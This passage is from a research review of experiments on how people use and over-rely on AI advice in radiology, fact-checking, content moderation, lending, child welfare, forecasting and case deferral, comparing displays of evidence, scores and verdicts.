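The three groups did equally well without AI, so the most experienced readers seem to have been better at dismissing the AI's false marks rather than at reading these scans in general. But if the groups were equal in size, each had only three readers, and one expert who was unusually resistant to the AI's marks could account for much of the difference. Also, a reader who found a scan slightly suspicious had not necessarily diagnosed an aneurysm.

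Skin-cancer examiners showed a similar pattern when the AI worked properly. Medical Xpress reports that experienced examiners switched to the AI's diagnosis only when they were unsure, while less experienced examiners trusted the AI more and gained more from it. Experts' caution therefore limits the benefit of AI advice as well as the harm, at least when the AI is good. Their caution did not fully protect the experts who saw the altered output.

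These radiology results mostly concern AI errors that overstate disease. Dratsch and colleagues found that inexperienced radiologists followed the AI more than experienced ones did when it suggested too high a category, and the aneurysm study tested false alarms. An expert can examine a harmless spot that the AI has marked and reject it, but has no mark to guide the search when the AI misses a cancer.

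AI can seriously harm diagnosis when it misses a disease. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports on a study in which the AI failed to flag some cancers. The median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39%. Readers also looked at those cancers less often and for less time. Asking radiologists to check the AI's marks more carefully would do little to help them find cancers it has not marked.

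### What the reading room adds

Most of these experiments included far more AI errors than a good program makes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, warns against applying the mammogram figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated and wrong on 12 of 40 images. By contrast, in a randomised trial of diagnosis from lung tissue samples, reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 aided readings, or 2.3%. Accuracy got worse with the AI in 32 readings, and in 12 of those the pathologist had adopted its error.

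The 10% figure (12 out of 120) understates how often pathologists followed the AI's mistakes, because a pathologist who would have been wrong without the AI can't lose accuracy by following it. Even so, the total harm was small, and improvements were more common than losses.

Researchers also tend to include too many patients with the disease in reader studies, because cancer is so rare in screening that a realistic set of images would contain almost none. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* notes that a higher share of cancers may shift radiologists' threshold without their noticing.

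The effect of a given shift also depends on prevalence. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an AI leads radiologists to find an additional 10% of all cancers and wrongly recall an additional 5% of healthy women. In a test set of 50 women with cancer and 50 without, they would find five more cancers and raise two or three more false alarms. Among 1,000 women of whom six have cancer, they would find about 0.6 more cancers and raise about 50 more false alarms. An AI that looks good in a reader study could therefore disappoint in screening.

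Doctors in these studies often know less about the patient than they would in a clinic. The chest X-ray experiment provided only a short note, and the study of radiologists' belief updating found that a fuller clinical history improved their readings. A history might expose a wrong AI diagnosis, so its absence could make doctors look more easily misled than they are. The light workload in these studies probably has the opposite effect, because a radiologist with a long list of scans has less time to check each suggestion than a volunteer with eight cases.

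Reader studies end at the diagnosis, so they measure how much wrong AI advice reduces diagnostic accuracy, not how much it harms patients. In clinical practice, colleagues, repeat tests and the course of the illness can reveal a wrong diagnosis before it does harm. Real consequences could also make doctors either check the AI more or hesitate to overrule it.

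## Does the form of AI help matter in content review?

The form of help seems to matter a good deal in content review, which includes judging whether claims are true, deciding whether posts break rules, and labelling data. Compared with people who see an AI's verdict, people who see only its evidence do much better when the AI is wrong and somewhat worse when it is right. Nearly all of these results come from people recruited online, not from professional reviewers.

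Fact-checking suits the classic comparison because the program works in separate steps. It searches for sources, picks out passages, reasons about them and gives a verdict. A designer can display only the passages, which are useful to read whatever verdict the program would have reached. By the copying test, the passages are information automation and the verdict is decision automation.

### Evidence with and without a verdict

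In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model to break a sentence into factual claims, search the web, quote the best evidence, reason about each claim and rate the whole sentence as accurate or inaccurate. The sentences came from answers Google's chatbot Gemini had given users. Raters trained in fact-checking supplied the correct ratings.

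The researchers wanted people to rate only the sentences on which the model was unsure, so their main results cover 280 low-confidence sentences. The model was right on 60.5% of them. Ten separate groups of online workers, averaging 72 people each, rated the sentences. One group had no AI help, and the others saw different parts of the model's output.

| What raters saw | All sentences | Model right | Model wrong |
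|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The last figure is calculated from the others in its row and the model's accuracy. Compared with no help, the reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points when the model was right and lowered it by slightly more when the model was wrong. Evidence alone gave about half of that gain and did no measurable harm. This single experiment produced the full lumberjack pattern, which none of the comparisons in news sorting, aviation or word puzzles had done.

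Evidence was the only form of help that significantly improved average accuracy (p = 0.023). This was one of nine comparisons, so the improvement is less certain than the p-value alone would indicate. It is more certain that wrong verdicts lowered accuracy when they came with reasoning or a confidence score (p < 0.001). A bare verdict did not significantly lower accuracy, and neither did evidence and reasoning without a verdict, although at least one of these results narrowly missed significance.

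Jain and colleagues conclude that showing raters only the model's evidence leads to more appropriate reliance. But these raters had no verdict to accept or reject, so the result is strictly that they made good use of the evidence.

The advantage also depended on the sentences and the raters. On sentences where the model was more confident, some displays with verdicts did better than evidence alone. In a later round, more practised raters got 74.1% of the 280 sentences right without help. Evidence no longer significantly changed their accuracy, and the model's full output, including its confidence, lowered it to 70.0% (p = 0.004). Raters who could double their hourly pay by being accurate still did worse when they saw wrong verdicts, whereas in the maze studies a larger bonus made people less likely to follow wrong recommendations.

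### Passages and generated explanations

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, found a similar pattern with an older model. They asked 80 online workers, in groups of 16, to judge 20 claims each that other people had written to be hard to check. Some workers saw ten passages from Wikipedia, and some saw an explanation from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) that included a verdict. ChatGPT was given the same passages, and its verdict was right on 78% of the claims.

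| Help | Accuracy, ChatGPT right | Accuracy, ChatGPT wrong | Time per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% | – |
| Passages | 79% | 54% | 2.5 min |
| Explanation with verdict | 87% | 35% | 1.0 min |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 2.7 min |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% | – |

Average accuracy was almost the same with passages (73%) as with explanations (74%), but people checked each claim about a minute and a half faster with explanations. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones.

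A rough test based on the published averages gives p of about 0.03 for the 19-point difference between passages and explanations when ChatGPT was wrong, and about 0.12 for the 8-point difference when it was right. However, the explanation group received a verdict but no passages, so comparing passages alone with passages plus an explanation better isolates the explanation's effect. In that comparison, the explanation added 8 points when it was right and subtracted 11 when it was wrong, but neither difference is significant with 16 people per group.

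Showing people arguments for both sides protected them from wrong verdicts about as well as showing them passages did, but it reduced the benefit of right verdicts more. ChatGPT could write a convincing argument for a false claim, sometimes by inventing a fact.

People may cope better with a wrong verdict if they can check the evidence without leaving the page. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (*Show me the evidence*, 2026) gave 208 online workers a verdict on each of eight claims, along with two documents they could open with a click. Participants could use the verdict or do more research. They used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, and a written explanation did not significantly change these rates. But explanations reduced checking. People without one opened all the documents 83% of the time, compared with 55% to 57% for people who had one.

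Half of the verdicts in that experiment were wrong, and participants lost nothing by choosing more research, so they had good reason to be cautious. Every participant saw a verdict, so the experiment can't show whether the documents would have worked better without one.

### Wrong and unsure fact-checks of headlines

Readers of a news feed are less likely than hired reviewers to study the evidence. For *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed 40 political headlines, half of them true, to 2,159 Americans. Some participants also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, and others saw fact-checks by people. One set said whether they believed each headline, and another said whether they would share it.

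ChatGPT called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. Of the 20 true headlines, it called only three true, called four false, and was unsure about 13. Its fact-checks did not significantly change how well people told true headlines from false ones, whereas human fact-checks widened the gap between belief in true and false headlines by 18 percentage points.

The average hides harm in particular cases. Belief in true headlines fell by about 13 points when ChatGPT called them false. Belief in false headlines rose by about 9 points when ChatGPT was unsure, and willingness to share them rose by about 10. Willingness to share true headlines, however, rose by 11 points when ChatGPT confirmed them. These breakdowns were exploratory, and the results for unsure answers to false headlines depend on just two headlines. Still, they suggest that an AI may influence people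 even when it gives no verdict. In a typical unsure answer, ChatGPT wrote that the event was possible but that it had no information about it, which some readers may have taken as mild support.

### Posts that may break the law

Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested recommendations in a task closer to moderation. They asked 450 people in Germany to go through a simulated social-media feed with two illegal posts and report each illegal post under the provision of German law it broke. A third had no AI. For another third, the AI highlighted one provision and gave a reason. For the rest, it gave arguments for and against several provisions without highlighting any. The AI's help was right for one illegal post and wrong for the other.

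When the AI was wrong, 74% of people who saw arguments chose the right provision, compared with 46% of people who saw a recommendation. When the AI was right, the figures were 82% and 87%, a difference that could be due to chance. People who saw arguments took longer, with a median of 236 seconds compared with 204.

Arguments protected people most when the wrong provision was legally close to the right one. When the wrong provision was plainly irrelevant, the regression estimates imply almost no advantage for arguments, probably because people could reject a bad recommendation without help. Choosing the right provision also didn't make people more lenient. When the AI pointed to a provision that was too broad, 92% of those who saw arguments and 82% of those who saw a recommendation chose a severe measure such as removal, though the difference was not significant.

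The break-even calculation in the first section shows how accurate an AI would need to be for a verdict or recommendation to give better average accuracy than the alternative.

| Experiment | Gain from the verdict, AI right | Loss from the verdict, AI wrong | Break-even reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, evidence against full reasoning and verdicts | 7 points | 19 points | 74% |
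| Si and colleagues, passages against explanations | 8 points | 19 points | 70% |
| Sekwenz and colleagues, arguments against a recommendation | 5 points | 28 points | 86% |

The thresholds are rough because the gains in the first column are small and uncertain. A good current model may exceed them on ordinary claims. Showing people its verdicts would then raise average accuracy, but they would still miss more of its errors than if they had seen only the evidence.

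### A shortlist of labels

An AI can also narrow the options without choosing one, which is level 3 on the ten-level scale. In *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling*, Desmond, Ashktorab and colleagues (2021) had 54 online workers sort 79 messages from telephone customers into 21 categories. Two groups saw the five categories the AI rated most likely and could click to see the rest. The AI was trained on 21 examples for one group and 221 for the other.

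| | No AI | Weaker AI | Stronger AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's top label right | – | 44% | 59% |
| Right label among the five | – | 86% | 94% |
| Workers' accuracy | 72% | 79% | 78% |
| Workers chose the AI's top label when it was wrong | – | 11% | 26% |

The weaker AI significantly improved accuracy even though its top label was usually wrong. A shortlist can do this because the right label is often further down, as it was for 42% of messages with the weaker AI.

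The stronger AI's advantage disappeared because workers followed more of its mistakes. They may have checked it less, as Dell'Acqua's model predicts. But the stronger AI's mistakes were probably on harder messages, which people would also get wrong on their own. The weaker AI was also often very confident when it was wrong, which may have made workers suspicious of it.

The list favored some of its five options over others by ranking them and showing a bar for the AI's confidence in each. It also made the other 16 labels harder to reach. Workers who opened the full list took 15 to 18 seconds per message, about twice as long as those who didn't, partly because the full list was no longer in alphabetical order.

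### Is evidence neutral?

In the fact-checking experiments, showing people only the evidence did little harm when the AI's verdict was wrong. But a program can find good sources and still draw the wrong conclusion from them, and someone who sees only the sources isn't exposed to that mistake. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence may have been sound even when the verdict was wrong, so their result doesn't show what happens when the evidence itself is misleading.

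Suppose a reviewer has to check whether a new law halved burglaries in a city. An AI finds two articles about the fall in recorded burglaries but misses a third, which explains that the police had changed how they counted burglaries. The AI's quotations are all genuine and it makes no recommendation, but the reviewer will probably call the claim true.

Si and colleagues found signs of this problem. For 18.5% of their claims, the ten passages lacked at least one sentence needed to reach the answer. People with passages were much less accurate on those claims than on the rest. Unaided people did not show this drop, so the claims themselves don't seem to have been harder.

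The experiment on illegal posts comes closest to testing slanted evidence. When the AI was wrong, the display without a recommendation gave stronger arguments for the wrong provision and played down the other provisions. People who saw this display were 8 points less accurate than when the arguments favoured the right provision. The equivalent drop was 41 points for people who saw a recommendation. Slanted evidence may therefore mislead people, but much less than a wrong recommendation with a reason attached. More skilful slanting could mislead people more, since some of the competing provisions had only minimal or placeholder arguments, which may have looked suspicious.

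People may also judge evidence by how it looks. When Warren and colleagues removed source names from their documents, some participants treated statistics as a sign that a document was reliable.

### Professional reviewers

There seems to be no experiment from 2025 or 2026 in which professional moderators or fact-checkers used the same AI with and without its verdict. *Show Me the Work* (2025) is an interview study of professional fact-checkers, so it can show what they want from AI tools but not how a wrong verdict affects their accuracy.

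The nearest evidence is from education. In *AI Knows Best?*, 95 people judged whether tutors had praised students correctly. Experienced tutors often overrode the AI when it was right, so they gained less from it than people without tutoring experience. Written reasoning made participants more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong, while highlighted text did not. If professional fact-checkers are similarly sceptical, verdicts may help them less than they help online workers. Wrong verdicts could still make them less accurate, since the more practised raters in the Google DeepMind experiment did worse with the model's full output than without any help.

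## Does the form of AI help matter in forecasting and risk assessment?

The form of help matters in risk assessment. Loan specialists made better decisions when they saw a yes-or-no signal from an AI than when they saw its full risk score, so showing output closer to a final decision can raise average accuracy. There is less evidence on how much harm each form does when the AI is wrong, partly because it is harder to tell when a forecast is wrong.

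### Moving part of the way

People who classify a picture or a post can only accept a suggested label or reject it. A forecaster gives a number, such as a 40% chance that a borrower will default, and can move any part of the way towards the AI's number. Researchers call the size of that move the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) ÷ (advice − initial).

If a forecaster starts at 40%, sees an AI forecast of 70% and settles on 55%, the weight on the AI's advice is 15/30 = 0.5. Someone who ignores the AI has a weight of 0, and someone who copies it has a weight of 1. The measure means very little when the advice is close to the first answer. For example, a forecaster who starts at 40%, sees 41% and settles on 45% has a weight of 5.

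Outcomes also arrive late or not at all. A bank never learns whether an applicant it turned away would have repaid. Even a known outcome reveals little about a single forecast. If an AI gives a borrower a 20% chance of default and the borrower defaults, the forecast may still have been sound, because one in five such borrowers is expected to default. Researchers therefore often use the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between forecast and outcome over many cases. If default counts as 1 and repayment as 0, this borrower's squared difference is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. It would have been 0.04 if the borrower had repaid.

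### Six ways to show a risk score

For *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen compared six displays in March 2019. They recruited US workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Of these, 1,156 predicted whether criminal defendants would be arrested again before trial or fail to appear in court, and 732 predicted whether borrowers would default. Each worker judged 40 real cases.

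The researchers trained a model for each task. Given one person with a bad outcome and one without, the models rated the first as riskier 66% of the time for defendants and 71% for borrowers. The table shows how much each display closed the accuracy gap between unaided people and the model.

| Display | Defendants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| No score | 0% | 0% |
| Model's score | 46% | 68% |
| Own prediction first, then the score | 60% | 82% |
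| Score, with the outcome after each case | 1% | 33% |

One more group got an answer form with the model's score already filled in, and another got an explanation along with the score. Both groups did better than unaided people, but neither differed significantly from the group that got only the score.

Every aided group saw a number it could submit as its answer. All five displays therefore worked as decision automation by the copying test from the first section, so the experiment can't show whether information is safer than a recommendation. It does suggest that filling in the answer for people, which makes it easier to accept, has little effect on average accuracy.

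People who predicted before seeing the model's score did best, unlike those who decided first in the studies of clinicians. Their advantage over people who were simply shown the score was small but significant in both tasks (p = 0.04 and 0.02). Much of their improvement over unaided people already appeared in their initial predictions, before they saw the score for that case. Green and Chen suggest that these participants had learned from the model's scores on earlier cases.

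Learning the outcomes made people's predictions worse. Each outcome was either yes or no, and after the first case many people moved their predictions towards 0% or 100%. In the defendant task, the share of predictions that matched the model's fell from 43% on the first case to an average of 26% on the rest.

The researchers also tested whether people gave more weight to the model's better predictions. They measured weight relative to the person's own first prediction or, if there wasn't one, the average unaided prediction for the same case. Only people who saw explanations when assessing loans gave better predictions more weight. When assessing defendants, people gave better predictions less weight with three of the five displays. The test scored each prediction by a single outcome, which depends partly on luck, so this result may not show a serious failure of judgement.

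The weight people gave the score also varied with the defendant's race. When the plain score was higher than unaided people's average prediction, people gave it an average weight of 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants. Having people predict before they saw the score cut that difference from 0.38 to 0.07.

### A yes or no instead of a score

*Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) tested whether people decide better when they see less of the AI's output. In October and November 2024, 149 US loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience approved or denied real past loan applications. Each specialist judged ten applications in each of five conditions and earned 10 cents for every correct decision. The AI gave the probability that the applicant would repay on time. In three conditions, the specialists learned only whether that probability was above or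 below a cut-off.

| What specialists saw from the AI | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% |
| Full score | 69.8% |
| Above or below 30 | 68.8% |
| Above or below 50 | 73.8% |
| Above or below 70 | 66.6% |

Approving everyone would have been right 66% of the time, and following the AI at a cut-off of 50 would have been right 82% of the time. The 50 cut-off's 4-point advantage over the full score is statistically significant, though it shrinks to 2.9 points after adjusting for differences between applications.

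The researchers had predicted that a cut-off of 50% would work best. Under their theory, the best cut-off is the one someone would use if they knew only the AI's score. Like the dermatologist's cut-off for removing a lesion, it depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. The experiment rewarded correct approvals and correct denials equally, so the predicted best cut-off was 50%. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan would set it at 80%.

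Less information can help if people give the AI too little weight. In an invented example, specialists move their estimates halfway towards the AI's, and applicants above the cut-off repay 80% of the time on average.

| Specialist's first estimate | AI score | Decision with the full score | Decision with "above 50" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 60% | 47.5%, deny | 57.5%, approve |
| 15% | 95% | 55%, approve | 47.5%, deny |

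In the experiment, the AI had all the information the specialists had, and their own judgement added nothing to its score, so approving was the better choice in both rows. The cut-off corrects the first decision by making a middling score look stronger, but leads to the wrong decision in the second by making a strong score look weaker. It helps overall if the first kind of case is more common.

A yes-or-no signal with a cutoff of 50 amounts to a recommendation, since a specialist could earn the most by copying it. Its success fits the prediction that a higher degree of automation improves routine performance. The yes-or-no format alone doesn't explain this success, because signals with cutoffs of 30 and 70 did no better than the full score.

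The averages also allow a rough estimate of what happened when the AI was wrong. Let A be the share of decisions that agreed with the AI's answer at a cut-off of 50, and assume that specialists agreed equally often whether it was right or wrong. Then

accuracy = 0.82A + 0.18(1 − A).

| What specialists saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78% | 22% |
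| Full score | 81% | 19% |
| Above or below 50 | 87% | 13% |

On these estimates, specialists who saw the recommendation gained 9 points when the AI was right and lost 9 when it was wrong, while those who saw the full score gained or lost 3. This is the lumberjack pattern, but it depends on the assumption. The assumption is reasonable for applications with the same score, because the specialists had no private information that could expose a mistake. But the AI's mistakes were probably most common near 50, where specialists with the full score could see that the prediction was uncertain, so the full score may have protected them better than the table shows.

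Dreyfuss and Hoong point out that Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found no benefit from a coarser signal in their fact-checking experiment. One possible reason is that fact-checkers could contribute when the AI was uncertain, so hiding its uncertainty did more harm.

### Wrong scores in a child-welfare office

A software fault gave researchers a rare chance to see how professionals treat wrong scores in real work. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied the staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide which ones to investigate. From August 2016, a tool showed them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on administrative records. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was high enough, the tool marked the call for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's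 approval to overrule it.

For a time, the fault fed some wrong values, often zeros, into the model. Most of the resulting scores were still close to correct, but some were far off. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with the decisions staff had made up to December 2017.

Staff often departed from the wrong scores:

- They investigated 66% of all calls marked as mandatory, but 57% of those that the tool should not have marked.
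- Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others.
- They investigated calls that should have been mandatory at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

Staff could catch these errors because they heard the call and could look up the correct records. They had also learned to make the decision before the tool existed. If a model made a bad prediction from correct records, staff would see fewer signs of the error.

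The study can't measure how much the wrong marks worsened staff decisions. Staff still investigated most of the wrongly marked calls, and the researchers could not recreate the fault for earlier calls to see what staff would have done without the mark. The comparison is better for scores that were too low. Before the tool was introduced, staff investigated 58% of the calls that the model would have marked as mandatory. Afterwards they investigated 71%. The rate hardly varied with the displayed score, so the low scores do not seem to have pushed it below the old level. It is unclear why the rate rose even for calls with low scores. Staff may have learned from the tool what a high-risk case looks like, or something else may have changed.

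A score counts as "wrong" here if it differs from what the working model would have calculated, whether or not it was accurate about the child. But investigators' later decisions support the staff. Among investigated calls in the 11 to 15 band, more than half of those with too low a score led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others.

### Forecasting with a language model

In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) gave some forecasters a deliberately poor assistant. On 21 November 2023, online participants forecast six quantities for the end of December, such as the number of migrants crossing the Mediterranean and the dollar's value in roubles. The analysis covers 991 people. Two groups used GPT-4-Turbo, then one of the strongest language models. The researchers instructed one group's assistant to follow the habits of excellent forecasters,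 and the other's to be overconfident and ignore how often similar events had happened. A control group had an older, weaker chatbot that gave no forecasts.

When the researchers asked each assistant directly for forecasts, the good one was off by 4% to 55% and the poor one by 13% to 471%. The table shows people's average error, in units that make the six questions comparable.

| Assistant | All six questions | Without the Bitcoin question |
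|---|---|---|
| Weak chatbot, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Good assistant | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Poor assistant | 0.64 | 0.47 |

People with the poor assistant did significantly better than the control group and, over all six questions, about as well as people with the good assistant. Those with the good assistant did better than those with the poor one only in an exploratory analysis that left out a question about Bitcoin's computing power.

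Bad forecasts may have helped because many people did not know even the right order of magnitude. On some questions, extreme guesses made the group averages differ by up to a factor of a thousand. The group with the poor assistant did worse than the control group only on the rouble question (0.78 against 0.67), and by a rough calculation that difference could be due to chance.

The experiment is a weak test of wrong advice, though. The assistants' direct forecasts may differ from what they told participants in conversation. For the number of commercial flights, the poor assistant's direct forecast was 46% off and the good one's was 4% off, yet people with the poor assistant made smaller errors. The experiment had no unaided group. Participants also didn't record a first answer, so their weight of advice is unknown. The comparison with the control group doesn't isolate the effect of giving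 a forecast, because the control chatbot was also a weaker model.

Studies of newer models have mainly measured how well they forecast alone. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) reports a Brier score of 0.135 for OpenAI's o3 and 0.023 for experts, where lower is better. But the experts' figure is a median, and their mean was 0.157, so the size and even the direction of the gap may depend on which average is used. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) tests a rule for combining forecasts that people and models made separately. Neither paper shows what people do after seeing a wrong forecast from a stronger model.

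### When partial adjustment softens the failure cost

Moving only part of the way limits the harm from a bad number. With a weight of advice w,

final error = (1 − w) × initial error + w × advice error.

Suppose a shop will sell 100 coats, and its manager first forecasts 90. If the AI forecasts 140, copying it would raise the manager's error from 10 coats to 40, an increase of 30. Moving halfway, to 115, would raise the error by only 5, because the manager's forecast was too low and the AI's too high, so the errors partly cancel out. If the AI had forecast 60, also too low, moving halfway, to 75, would have raised the error by 15, exactly half the increase from copying. In general, someone who moves a fraction w of the way toward the advice suffers at most w times the harm of copying bad advice, and gets at least w times the benefit of copying good advice.

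This reduces the harm any display does when the AI is wrong, but displays that lead people to give the AI's advice more weight will usually still do more harm than others.

The apparent source of advice can also increase the weight people give it. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), a field experiment at a large German savings bank, customers made investment decisions, saw advice and then decided again. They followed the advice more closely when it came from a banker who had used the AI and had the final say on the advice than when it came from the AI alone, especially for riskier investments. The bankers' changes made the advice neither better nor worse on average. Customers earned more by following it here, but a banker's involvement could also make bad advice more persuasive.

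Partial adjustment gives less protection when the number leads to a yes-or-no decision. A loan officer who estimates a 40% chance of repayment, sees a mistaken AI estimate of 90% and moves halfway towards it ends at 65%. With a cut-off of 50%, the officer approves the loan, as they would have if they had copied the AI. An officer who starts at 5% ends at 47.5% and rejects the loan. Adjusting only partway therefore prevents some bad loans but doesn't reduce the losses on those still approved.

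## Should the system decide some cases alone?

Letting an AI decide the cases it is confident about can be more accurate on average than either full automation or human review of every case. This works only if people do better than the AI on the remaining cases, and it leaves the AI's confident mistakes unchecked.

In nearly all the experiments so far, a person made the final decision on every case. A designer can instead let the program decide some cases alone and leave the rest to people, so the degree of automation varies from case to case. If the program is rarely wrong on the cases it decides, this could bring most of the benefit of high automation with few of its failures.

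### Shifting control over time

Human-factors researchers have long studied a related idea, adaptive automation, in which control of a task moves back and forth between person and machine. The switch can follow a fault or other event, a sign that the operator is overloaded, or a drop in the operator's performance. For example, software could take over steering a remote-controlled vehicle when the operator gets busy and hand it back when the workload falls.

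Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled 35 studies that compared such flexible arrangements with fixed automation or manual work. Task performance improved by a Hedges' g of about 0.35 (95% CI 0.10 to 0.60), and workload fell by about 0.50. People also coped better with failures and critical events (g about 0.30, 0.05 to 0.55). This suggests that handing control back to people now and then reduces the harm when automation fails. But the result combines people's awareness of the situation with their actual recovery from failures, and the comparison groups include both fixed automation and no automation.

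Deferral divides the work by case, rather than by time as adaptive automation does. A program that screens skin lesions, for example, closes the cases that look harmless and passes the others to a dermatologist, however busy or bored the dermatologist is. The dermatologist never sees the easy lesions, whereas an operator who regains control under adaptive automation does the whole task for a while, including the easy parts.

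### Learning which cases to pass on

The simplest way to divide cases is a confidence threshold, where the program decides a case if it gives its own answer a high enough probability and passes the rest to a person. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, pointed out that this ignores how good the person is. If a program often misses melanomas that lack pigment, but the doctor who would receive those cases misses them even more often, the program should decide them despite its uncertainty.

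Their alternative is learned deferral, which works as follows:

1. The designer collects past cases with the correct answers and the person's own decisions.
2. A predictor gives an answer for each case.
3. An assignment rule sets s to 0 if the program keeps the case and to 1 if it passes the case to the person.
4. Training adjusts the predictor and the rule together to make the joint loss as small as possible.

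The joint loss, added up over all cases, is

L = Σ [(1 − s) × program's loss + s × person's loss].

If every mistake counts as 1, L is the number of mistakes made by whoever decided each case.

Here is an invented example with 100 photographs of skin lesions. An answer counts as "sure" if the program's confidence is above a threshold of, say, 85%.

| Photographs | Number | Program right | Dermatologist right |
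|---|---|---|---|
| Program sure | 60 | 57 | 54 |
| Program unsure, pigmented lesion | 30 | 20 | 26 |
| Program unsure, unpigmented lesion | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| All | 100 | 83 | 84 |

With the threshold, the program decides 60 cases and the dermatologist 40. Together they get 57 + 26 + 4 = 87 right, more than either alone. Learned deferral would also leave the unpigmented lesions with the program, raising the total to 57 + 26 + 6 = 89.

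A dermatologist's time costs money, so the loss can include a fee for each case passed on, as *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) explains. If the fee is a tenth of the loss from a mistake, the threshold split has a total loss of 13 + 4 = 17, the same as the program alone. Learned deferral still has a lower loss, at 11 + 3 = 14.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved that when all mistakes count equally and passing is free, the best rule is to pass a case if the person is at least as likely as the program to be right. To train a program to follow this rule, they treat "pass" as one more label. The program spreads its probability over the ordinary labels and "pass", and its training loss on each case is

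−log p(correct label) − m × log p(pass),

where m is 1 if the person got the case right and 0 otherwise. The program therefore always gains from putting probability on the correct label, and gains from putting it on "pass" only when the person was right.

Suppose that, for a certain kind of lesion, the program's best answer is right 65% of the time and the dermatologist is right 75% of the time. The loss is smallest when the program divides its probability between its best answer, the other answer and "pass" in the ratio 65 : 35 : 75, or about 37%, 20% and 43%. "Pass" has the highest probability, so the program passes the case to the dermatologist.

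Training the two parts together also lets a program with limited capacity concentrate on the cases people find hard. Mozannar and Sontag tested this with small photographs of ten kinds of objects and animals. They simulated a person by drawing from the labels crowdworkers had given each picture, and this simulated person was right 95.2% of the time. The jointly trained system classified 52% of the pictures itself, left the rest to the simulated person, and got 96.3% right overall. A second system, which estimated the program's and the person's confidence separately and then compared them, classified 79% itself and got 95.1% right overall, no better than the simulated person alone.

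A system with a good reviewer can still perform badly, because much depends on which cases the reviewer gets. In another simulation, a program flagged harmless tweets as offensive more often when they were in African-American English. The gap was 23 percentage points for the program and only 3 for the simulated moderator. When the two divided the tweets by comparing confidence, the gap grew to 45 points.

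These methods assume that someone who was right on 75% of unclear lesions when easy ones were mixed in will still be right on 75% when they see only unclear ones. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites more recent work on multiple experts, missing expert labels, workload limits and data that change over time. Whether people behave the same once a program selects their cases is a separate question, which experiments with simulated experts cannot answer.

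### Rules that people write

A designer can ask people to write the assignment rule instead of learning it from data. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* by having 240 US crowdworkers write keyword rules for a content moderation model that detects abusive comments. A conditional delegation rule has the form "if a comment contains this word and the model classifies it as abusive, report it". The model has no effect on comments that contain none of the chosen words.

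To find good rules, participants searched for a word, read comments that contained it and checked the model's labels. They had to submit at least ten rules and earned a bonus for abusive comments reported, minus a penalty for harmless ones. Some participants also saw which words had led the model to its labels. A comparison group had no model and wrote manual rules, which reported every comment containing the chosen word. Many volunteer moderators on Reddit already work this way.

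The researchers had trained the model on Wikipedia comments. Half of the participants wrote rules for other Wikipedia comments and half for Reddit comments, where the model did worse. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its reports that are right with the share of abusive comments it finds, was about 0.8 on Wikipedia and about 0.6 on Reddit. Participants didn't know how accurate the model was.

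| Comments | Delegation rules against the model alone | Delegation rules against manual rules |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | More precise | More precise |
| Reddit | More precise | No more precise |

On Wikipedia, some of the best delegation rules used ordinary words. "You" would be a terrible manual rule, but the model was good at telling an insult from a normal form of address. On Reddit, people who saw a list of the model's most influential words wrote sets of rules with lower precision (the share of reported comments that are abusive) than people without a model. The list included a common swear word that Reddit users often write without meaning abuse, and many participants turned it into a rule.

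Lai and colleagues describe the Wikipedia result as complementary performance. But the human baseline there is a simple word filter, not a person reading comments, so it is easier to beat than the baseline in most of the experiments above. Precision also does not count abusive comments that no rule covers.

The Reddit comments show why a confidence threshold can be a poor substitute for such rules. Even when the model reported only comments it rated at least 93% likely to be abusive, just 58% of its reports were correct. A threshold that works on familiar data can therefore let through many mistakes on unfamiliar data, without anything in the model's output showing that the data has changed.

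### Testing a division of work with real people

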